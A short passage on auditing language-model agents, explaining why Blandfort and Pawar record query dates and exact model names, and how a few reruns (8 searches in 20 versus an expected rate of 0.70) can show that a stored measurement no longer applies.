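The date matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar record the query dates and the exact name of each model, and treat their saved measurements as the reference for their results. A small number of reruns can show whether an old record still applies. Suppose the agent searches in only 8 of 20 new reruns a month later. A result that low would occur about one time in 200 if the true probability were still 0.70, so the auditor should measure the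 distribution again.
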